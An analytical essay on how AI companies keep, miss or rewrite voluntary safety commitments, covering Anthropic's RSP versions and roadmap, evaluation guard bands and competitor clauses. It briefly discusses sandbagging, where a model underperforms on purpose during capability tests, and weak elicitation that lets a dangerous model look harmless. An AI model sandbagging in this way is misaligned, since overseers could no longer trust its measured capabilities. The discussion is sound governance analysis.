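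Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. That could explain some of the zeros on model weight security, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to score two out of three. Other zeros may reflect a promise poorly suited to some signatories, which develop few models of their own and have few weights to protect.

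High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received the points even though they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. A company could also earn points by describing a safeguard that it applied badly, because the researchers read documents and did not inspect systems. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but that promise was easy to keep because they already had reason to report them to sell the models.

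Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and whether they changed anything as a result. The promises would still have no deadlines, but the report would, and everyone could see if it was missing.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it tells the vendor privately and allows 90 days for a fix. If the flaw is still not fixed by then, the team publishes the technical details. Google has promised to publish on time, but vendors never promised to meet the deadline and no law requires them to.

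Since February 2015, Project Zero has given vendors up to 14 extra days only if they tell it, before the 90 days run out, that they have scheduled a fix for a specific day within those 14 days. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the limit is seven days, with up to three more on request. In 2021 the team also began waiting 30 days after an on-time fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix.

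Between February 2015 and July 2019, vendors fixed 1,224 of 1,434 flaws (85%) within the first 90 days, according to Project Zero's FAQ on the policy. They fixed another 174 in the 14-day grace period, and only 36 (2.5%) became public without a fix. In a later review, the team reported that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline that year, and 14% needed the grace period.

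Most vendors finished well before day 90, even though they could have treated day 104 as the real deadline. These figures are evidence against the idea that any leeway teaches companies to wait. It probably helps that the grace period is short, can be used only once, and requires the vendor to name the day it will finish. A vendor with no fix under way can therefore tell that it has almost no chance of an extension.

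Project Zero also avoids the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Publishing an unfixed flaw on day 90 can help criminals, so someone who judged each case separately would often decide to wait a little longer. The team instead applies the same rule to everyone and accepts that users of the 36 unfixed products faced some added danger. People can reasonably object that this danger was too great, and whether they are right depends on how many other flaws vendors fixed sooner because they believed the team would publish on schedule.

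This arrangement would be hard to copy directly for AI safety. Project Zero discovers the flaw, so the vendor cannot prevent publication by staying silent, whereas an AI company usually runs the important tests itself and holds the results. Fixing a flaw is also a fairly well-defined job that vendors do all the time and their customers want done, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take to make a new kind of model safe.

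### Climate pledges and the label "commitment removed"

Companies have made dated promises about greenhouse gas emissions for much longer than about AI, and two bodies of evidence show what happened to them. The first comes from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' emissions targets are consistent with climate science. A company can begin by signing a public commitment to set a target, and then has 24 months to submit one. If it misses that deadline, the initiative changes the company's entry in a public database to "commitment removed".

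In March 2024 the initiative applied that label to 239 companies that had not obtained approval for long-term net-zero targets in time, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Some still had approved near-term targets. Some had signed before the initiative published its net-zero standard in October 2021, so they had promised to meet criteria that did not yet exist. The label does not distinguish these companies from those that simply neglected their promises.

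The prospect of public removal did not make every company keep its commitment, but outsiders could see which ones had failed. If the initiative had deleted their entries, the database would have contained only companies in good standing, and a reader would have concluded that the system was working perfectly. METR's list similarly names the signatories that have published no framework, six companies that readers would otherwise have missed.

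*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang et al., *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The targets were precise, with a number and a year. Of these companies, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on theirs and never gave a result. The remaining 61% or so reported success.

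Jiang and co-authors then tested whether missing a target affected a company's share price, the tone of its press coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. They found no significant effect on any of these, although announcing the targets had improved both press coverage and ratings. The researchers attribute the lack of consequences partly to low awareness, since hardly anyone outside the companies seems to have noticed the failures.

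Companies went silent about their targets more than three times as often as they admitted missing them. Silence makes sense if a company expects no one to ask, because an admission carries some risk of bad publicity. Counting only the admitted failures gives a failure rate of 9%, but the true rate could be as high as 39%. The success rate may also overstate what companies did, because they chose their own targets, some of which were probably easy, and pandemic shutdowns cut many companies' emissions in 2020 without any effort on their part.

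### What the kept promises had in common

The table compares the cases by what the company had to deliver, who kept the record, and what followed a failure.

| Promise or deadline | What was due, and when | Who kept the record | Consequence of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frameworks | A document by 10 February 2025 | METR and The Midas Project | Criticism | At most 10 of 20 finished in time |
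| xAI's final framework | A document "within three months" | The Midas Project | Criticism | 102 days late |
| White House commitments | Mostly general efforts, no date | Wang and colleagues, afterwards | None | Public evidence for 53% on average |
| Project Zero | A fix within 90 days, or 104 with grace | Project Zero | Publication of the flaw | 97.5% in time |
| Science Based Targets | A target for approval within 24 months | The initiative | A public label | 239 commitments removed in March 2024 |
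| 2020 emissions targets | A stated cut by 2020 | Few people, until Jiang and co-authors | None that they could measure | 9% missed, 31% disappeared |

This comparison covers only a few very different tasks, so it can't prove which feature matters most, but it suggests that precision is not enough to ensure that a promise is kept. The emissions targets were very precise, yet almost a third of them disappeared. Precision does allow outsiders to establish that a company failed, which nobody could do with a promise to protect children "generally".

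Broken promises are harder to overlook when someone outside the company keeps a record of them. The Midas Project noticed within days that xAI had missed its date. Otherwise, readers might have taken xAI's August framework for an ordinary publication. Anthropic's public log of its own dated goals is useful, but it would carry more weight if somebody else kept it. Still, xAI took another three months to publish after The Midas Project complained, so exposure alone may do little to hurry a company that is willing to put up with criticism.

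The clearest success came where the party under the deadline could not stop the consequence. A vendor knows from the first day that it can ask Project Zero for a 14-day extension but not a 30-day one. None of the voluntary AI promises works this way. The company that made the promise can publish late, redefine the document or release the model regardless, and the worst it can expect is an unfavourable article or a low grade. xAI's December 2025 update comes closest to a counterexample, but a statute that the company could not postpone lay behind that deadline.

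## What happens when an AI company misses or moves its own deadline?

When Anthropic has missed or moved one of its own safety deadlines, it has usually disclosed the change, explained it, and then adjusted the goal or the rule. Nobody outside the company could impose a penalty. Anthropic makes a good case study because it publishes dated goals and keeps their old wording, but this also makes its lapses easier to find than those of companies that publish less. Google, for example, promised a report on dangerous capabilities but never set a date for it, so it has no deadline to miss. It would therefore be unfair to rank Anthropic below competitors that promised less by counting its lapses. In early 2026, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI still hoped that other companies would publish goals like Anthropic's.

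### A three-day delay and a three-month extension

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its three-monthly tests for dangerous capabilities three days late. It said the delay had improved "elicitation", the work of drawing out everything a model can do. If elicitation is poor, a dangerous model can look harmless.

Doubling the testing interval from three months to six added about thirty times the length of the overrun. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change more broadly to the three-month cycle, which had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is plausible, and the new rule also called for a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, even if six months had not passed.

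Anthropic listed other shortfalls in the same disclosure. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company also replaced some test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, which was arguably a breach. It judged that these lapses and its failure to establish the sixfold safety buffer in one domain all posed minimal risk. The missing techniques fit the claim that teams were rushed, though a good checklist might have prevented the omissions as well as three more months would have.

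The two lessons Anthropic drew best illustrate the objection to a company rewriting the rule it broke. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. A regulator might have accepted only the second lesson, or kept the three-month rule and added a two-week grace period. Anthropic had no regulator to negotiate with, so its preferred remedy became the rule.

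### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has always described the RSP as a document that it would revise. These are the changes that matter most for leeway.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Three-month testing interval; a commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six-month interval; less prescriptive testing methods |
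| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No implied commitment to pause; new safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
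| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; a duty to disclose redactions; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff |

Some of these changes make the policy stricter, and several are housekeeping. The two most contested ones came in May 2025 and February 2026.

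The May 2025 change concerned Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm, and it includes a security standard against the theft of model weights. Until 14 May, the standard excluded only one type of insider, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insider. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer had to protect against a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model for private reasons.

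The timing looks bad because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard at most 17 days before it first had to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still placed every existing model under the weaker ASL-2, and the company activated ASL-3 before the end of the same month.

Anthropic justified the change by saying it was mainly concerned about amateurs getting dangerous help from a model. It argued that someone finding a general way around the model's safeguards, a "jailbreak", could give many amateurs that help and was more likely than a theft of the model's weights. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them were capable of stealing the weights. This reasoning may be sound, but it would have been just as sound six months earlier, when no deadline was near.

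In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He doesn't say that this was why Anthropic changed the text, but his account suggests that the stricter reading would have been hard to satisfy by May.

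The February 2026 change was larger. Version 3.0 dropped the public commitment in version 2.2 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers had taken this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, although a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved the most demanding future measures, such as security against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

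Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Version 2.2 required Anthropic, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 left only a higher threshold in place. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

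### The dispute over version 3

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He stresses that he speaks only for himself. In his view, a public goal is most useful as a "forcing function" that makes a large organisation do work it would otherwise put off. He thinks the RSP did this for jailbreak defences, which required engineers, sales staff and outside partners to cooperate. The public commitment gave them a shared reason to do so. He isn't sure the result justified all the effort, but he is confident that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the RSP.

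The higher safety levels had the opposite effect, according to Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope. He concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable, just as a runner trying for a personal best will go faster than one trying for a world record.

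Karnofsky also describes a perverse incentive. Anthropic's policy would have required a very costly slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to one.

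This is a serious argument, and it applies to any safety rule under which a company measures its own compliance. But the pressure comes from both the heavy consequence and the company's control over the measurement. Version 3.0 mainly removed the consequence. Anthropic could instead have kept it and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about outside review but calls it experimental, and Anthropic said in February that it was still running pilots.

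The remaining argument is that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety research and policy. Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone into acting. He expects a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and a pause then might look like crying wolf.

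Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. It doesn't require any particular test result or approval before a release. At most, Anthropic has to make a strong argument that the risk is under control, and Anthropic itself judges the argument. Mowshowitz argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the risk is under control. He writes that, for outsiders, the point of the old policy's levels was to make Anthropic either take an expensive precaution or admit that it hadn't. He also worries that a company that no longer plans for a pause will lose the practical ability to carry one out.

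Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive as they studied it. In a GovAI post giving their own opinions, they accept that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, but they had never thought a pause likely. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the footnote to get out of it, or drop it openly and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

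Anthropic would probably not have wanted to keep its promise to pause when it fell due, which is the kind of problem Kydland and Prescott described. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise was less reliable than it appeared.

The earlier promise was still worth something because, as Mowshowitz argues, breaking a clear promise forces a public admission. Under version 3, Anthropic can state in a published Risk Report that the risk is high and release the model anyway. That is still an admission, but Williams and Freund expect it to attract much less attention than a broken promise would have. Anthropic deserves some credit for the timing. Karnofsky argued that changing the policy at the last possible moment would send a worse signal than changing it early, and by that standard the February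 2026 rewrite looks better than the May 2025 footnote.

### The roadmap, goal by goal

In exchange, Anthropic offers transparency that includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. It logs changes to the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and preserves the wording of goals it has finished or altered (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In the table, "Claude" is Anthropic's family of models, and its "constitution" is a public document describing how the company wants them to behave.

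| Goal | Original date | Changed date | Position on 19 October 2026 | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Logged as complete on 2 April | It began two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed on 29 March | It set no follow-up goal because other internal processes would drive the work |
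| Plan a highly secure research environment (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | It gave priority to wider security improvements, and later set physical controls aside |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Logged as complete on 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfils the goal |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None | Achieved | The prototype runs on live traffic |
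| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October | It is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective |
| Outperform outsiders at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Its system matched or beat the best outside entries |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending | None needed yet |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending | None needed yet |
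| Improve security "across the board" | 1 July 2027 | None | Pending | It added data centres and platform security to the goal in October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Pending, set in October | New policy goal |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Pending, set in October | New policy goal |

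Seven goals had closed by 19 October. Anthropic reported six as achieved, one of them after a postponement, and retired the seventh. That is a respectable record, but the totals leave out complications in several entries.

The security project is the clearest case of a moved deadline. On 2 April Anthropic gave itself 43 days to list the components of an extremely secure research environment and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it added 138 days. It said it wanted to put the staff and money into wider security improvements, which it thought would do more good, and had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

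By October the company had built a prototype, made an inventory of the controls it needed and begun to introduce them. Phase 1 required only an inventory and an analysis, so the prototype went further than the promise in one respect. But the work described as "broadly achieved" also had gaps. The original project called for matching physical security, which Anthropic says it did not focus on, "in favor of other work". The log also contains no estimate of timelines, only a remark that Anthropic had explored the systems that would take longest to change.

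Defenders of extensions can point out that Anthropic was sceptical about isolated networks in May, yet by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. These may not be quite the same thing, but the company evidently did not abandon the project when the deadline moved. Critics can reply that Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" weakening goals merely because it couldn't carry them out. It is almost impossible to judge from outside whether a team is unable to finish or has chosen to work on something else.

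For a time the roadmap gave the new deadline as 15 September, and in July Anthropic corrected it to 30 September. Without the log's May entry, which had already set the 30 September date, a reader could easily have mistaken the correction for a second extension.

Anthropic changed one of the duties in its constitution goal before the deadline. At first it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company revises the text internally on 1 March and deploys such a model on 1 June. The public update would be due on 30 May under the original wording and on 30 August under the new wording. The change was therefore an extension as well as a clarification, though there may be a good reason for the public constitution to describe only the text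 that deployed models were trained on.

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, reporting that it had done much of the work. It said it had kept the constitution public and current and had used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had also started checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, but ended the routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

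The shortfall was in red-teaming, which here means attacking the company's own arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic had tested its methods on models that it had made misaligned on purpose, but "not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had expressed high confidence in the non-interpretability parts of its alignment assessments, including this red-teaming, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability work, which went ahead. Anthropic labels the outcome "retired", although "partly missed" would be more informative.

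The best evidence is for the goal that Anthropic met early, which was to match or beat the outsiders its bug bounty programme pays to find jailbreaks. Anthropic ran its automated system on eight questions against three generations of safeguards, making 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It did so within 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished 87 days before the deadline.

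Even here, the test was a little narrower than the goal, because it used only the safeguards against biological weapons and the goal also covered chemical ones. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, which would let outsiders check whether the questions were a fair sample.

Some of Anthropic's pending goals will be hard to fail. One is to publish its proposal on the pace of AI by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to, so Anthropic would fail only if it did neither. The security goal for July 2027 is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, which allows some to remain unfinished. The goal on embedded evaluators is simpler to judge because Anthropic must publish a proposal on that subject by 15 December.

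### Who grades the goals, and what follows a miss

The first part of the test of credible accountability is whether outsiders can tell if a company met its duty. The roadmap does well on this for dates and less well for results. Outsiders can see that the security project moved from May to September, but not whether the prototype works, and Anthropic does the grading. The public roadmap also contains redactions, though all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version.

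Another weakness is that Anthropic logs results late. Three goals were due on 30 September or 1 October, but Anthropic did not post the results until 19 October. Until then, readers could not tell whether the company had met them. Anthropic also logged the policy roadmap a week after its target date. The entry records that Anthropic considered the goal fulfilled by 8 July, but does not include the date it published the framework. Anthropic promises updates on its goals but sets no deadline for posting them.

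Explanation is the strongest part of the record. Nearly every change comes with a reason, and the RSP requires Anthropic to discuss roadmap changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. This requirement may affect decisions. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues considered changing the jailbreak safeguards, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a public report. He is an insider defending a system he designed, but the claim is specific and believable. The next Risk Report will show whether Anthropic counts the constitution goal as missed.

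The roadmap is weakest on what happens after a missed goal. Anthropic says its goals are "not hard commitments". Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews to provide enough pressure. He admits this is a weaker threat than having to stop training new models, and that nobody yet knows whether it will work. The companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets suffered no measurable harm, so embarrassment may achieve little when few people are paying attention. GovAI's reviewers suggested Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its goals. This would make it harder to withhold resources from a goal and then declare it less important, though it would not penalize a missed goal.

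Two other mechanisms could catch breaches of the RSP itself. The first is a third-party review, held about once a year, in which the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. The reviewer should notice if a Risk Report came out a month late, but is not tasked with judging whether the tests behind it were useful.

The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings of this review. Anthropic does commit to asking outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to write a public report. However, it must arrange an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published Risk Report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A review requested by the Trust can stay private.

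The second mechanism is an internal channel for staff to report possible breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish. Version 2.2 described reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which is awkward because that officer also carries out and interprets the policy. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

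Under version 3.4, Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, protect the person who made it from retaliation, correct any confirmed breach and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. An employee's report can therefore lead the company to correct a breach without the public learning of it.

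## How far may a model fall short of a safety threshold?

Nobody can measure a model's distance from a safety threshold as exactly as they can count the days a report is late. A test only estimates what the model can do, so a model that scores just below a limit may really be above it. Laboratories that check weighing scales or test water for mercury have the same problem, and they decide in advance how much to allow for measurement error. AI companies have rarely set a numerical allowance, which leaves them a lot of discretion when a result is close to the threshold.

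### Simple and guarded acceptance

The standard guidance comes from JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement. Its simplest rule, called simple acceptance, passes an item if its measured value is within the limit. Because measurements can err in either direction, this rule sometimes passes an item that is over the limit, which harms whoever relies on the item (the "consumer's risk"), and sometimes fails one that is within the limit, which harms its maker (the "producer's risk"). The chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for an item that measures almost exactly at the limit.

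Under guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by at least a set distance, called a guard band, which depends on the uncertainty of the measurement. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty, a measure of the typical error. The chance that a passed item is really over the limit is then at most 2.3%. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, gives the risk for other widths. It is under 0.16% for a band of three times the standard uncertainty and up to 5% for a band of about 1.7 times. A wider band also fails more items that are actually within the limit.

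Sometimes uncertainty about a measurement should benefit the party being measured. Police who fine a driver need to be confident that the driver was speeding, so they can add a tolerance margin to the limit. JCGM gives the example of a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a car was over the limit, the police should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

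Simple acceptance can be reasonable if the measurement is good enough. In one JCGM example, an instrument passes on its measured error alone, provided the uncertainty of the check is no more than a third of the permitted error. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty altogether.

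ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. It also says that the customer, who chooses the rule, takes the risk of a wrong decision. This arrangement doesn't suit AI well, because a developer usually runs the test, chooses the rule and receives the result, while much of the harm from a wrongly passed model would fall on other people.

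### A worked example

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it succeeds in no more than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended test network. The model succeeds in 14 of 100 runs. Under simple acceptance it passes, since 14% is below 20%.

Under guarded acceptance, the developer must also consider how high the true rate could plausibly be. Let *p* be the observed share of successes, *n* the number of runs, and *z* = 1.645, the value for a one-sided 95% bound. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives

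upper bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, this is (0.14 + 0.0135 + 0.0587)/1.0271, or about 20.7%. The model fails, because a true rate slightly above the limit would still fit the results.

If the developer runs the test 400 times and the model succeeds 56 times, the success rate is again 14%, but the bound falls to about 17.1% and the model passes. The model is no safer than before. It passes because the additional runs give the developer a more precise estimate of its success rate.

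Equivalently, the Wilson bound is below a limit *L* exactly when *p* is below *L* − *z*√(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*). Halving the buffer subtracted from *L* takes four times as many runs. For a 20% limit, the buffer is 6.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 3.3 points with 400, so the model may succeed at most 13 times in 100 runs or 66 times in 400.

The table shows how often two models would pass, assuming that each run is independent of the others.

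| True success rate | Simple acceptance, 100 runs | Guarded acceptance, 100 runs | Guarded acceptance, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (within the limit) | 93% | 35% | 82% |
| 25% (over the limit) | 15% | Under 0.5% | Almost never |

Under guarded acceptance with only 100 runs, the safer model fails about two times in three, but its developer can improve those odds by doing more runs. Simple acceptance gives the developer of a dangerous model a reason to do fewer. The 25% model passes 15% of the time with 100 runs, but more than half the time with only ten. A developer could also repeat a failed 100-run test and report only the pass. With five attempts, the 25% model would pass at least once more than half the time, which is a good reason to fix the number of runs in advance as well as the limit.

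### Errors that more runs cannot fix

This arithmetic covers only random error. If the testers prompt the model badly or give it poor tools, the measured success rate will be too low, and more runs won't correct it. Suppose the model succeeds 14% of the time in the company's tests but would succeed 28% of the time for a skilled attacker. After 40,000 runs, the upper bound would be about 14.3%, a precise estimate but only about half the true figure.

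The limit also has to account for attackers who try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 14% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 78% chance of at least one success. Anthropic admitted that it left some basic techniques out of some of its early tests, including taking the best of several attempts.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To approximate what an attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome that, it plans to use a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities, which amounts to guarded acceptance.

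The framework is less strict about the final decision. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but an internal advisory group then judges all the evidence. That is sensible when the tests are crude, since a score can be misleadingly high or low. But it also means an outsider can't tell from a model's score alone whether OpenAI should have put it above or below the threshold.

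### Buffers for models that keep improving

A guard band allows for measurement error. AI companies also need a buffer because a model that is safely below a threshold now may cross it before the next test.

Anthropic formerly used a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. If a company shows that its model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and tests again after a fourfold increase, the model at the second test should still need 1.5 times as much to become dangerous. Showing that a model has such a buffer requires predicting how dangerous abilities grow with compute, and Anthropic said its techniques could not do this confidently. In the domain where it fell short, it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions", though it accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

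According to Anthropic's changelog, the policy that replaced the buffer required the company to argue that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This at least put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but nobody outside the company could say how far was sufficient.

The EU code of practice, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, such as from weak elicitation, as well as later improvements in capabilities and people getting around safeguards. These are the right things to allow for, but the code lets each signatory decide how large the margin is.

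Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. The company sets an alert threshold below each level so that its tests give warning if a model might reach the level before the next round of testing. As with Anthropic's buffer, the warning comes in time only if the company predicts progress correctly. The framework doesn't set a numerical distance between the alert threshold and the level, so a reader can't tell from the text alone how cautious the policy is.

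### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some frameworks let a company lower its own requirements in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It may then reduce its own safeguards if that doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

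Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about OpenAI's new framework. Several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily, but the clause meant OpenAI might release even a model with Critical capabilities if a rival had released a similar one. Under its previous policy, OpenAI had said it would not release anything above "medium" risk.

Anthropic's current policy promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if all relevant competitors can make such an argument. Neither promise applies if Anthropic lacks a clear lead and at least one relevant competitor cannot make that argument, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

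Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to a risk that is already high across the industry. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

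| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Disclosure attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | A public announcement and supporting information |
| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's own share looks small | Go ahead despite the high risk | A comparison with rivals and an account of its reasoning |
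| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own protocols | None specific to the clause |

The case for these clauses is that one company's caution may achieve little by itself. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model barely slow them and inconvenience honest users. For a similar reason, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. A written clause with conditions is also better than a promise that a company quietly drops under pressure.

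But increases in risk that look negligible to each company can add up. If five developers each loosen their safeguards and each adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add about two points. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's doesn't prevent this, because the rival's may be very poor. OpenAI also takes competitors into account when it judges whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient. Its advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and that step has no announcement requirement of its own.

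OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can relax its safeguards, so it should keep them in place when it is unsure. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and in those cases the promise does not bind it. OpenAI's clause is better designed for handling uncertainty, though Anthropic requires more senior approval and a fuller explanation.

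### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards its framework required at that level against a model acting on its own harmful aims. If true, this would have violated SB 53, which obliges OpenAI to follow its published framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

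OpenAI denied any breach but called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

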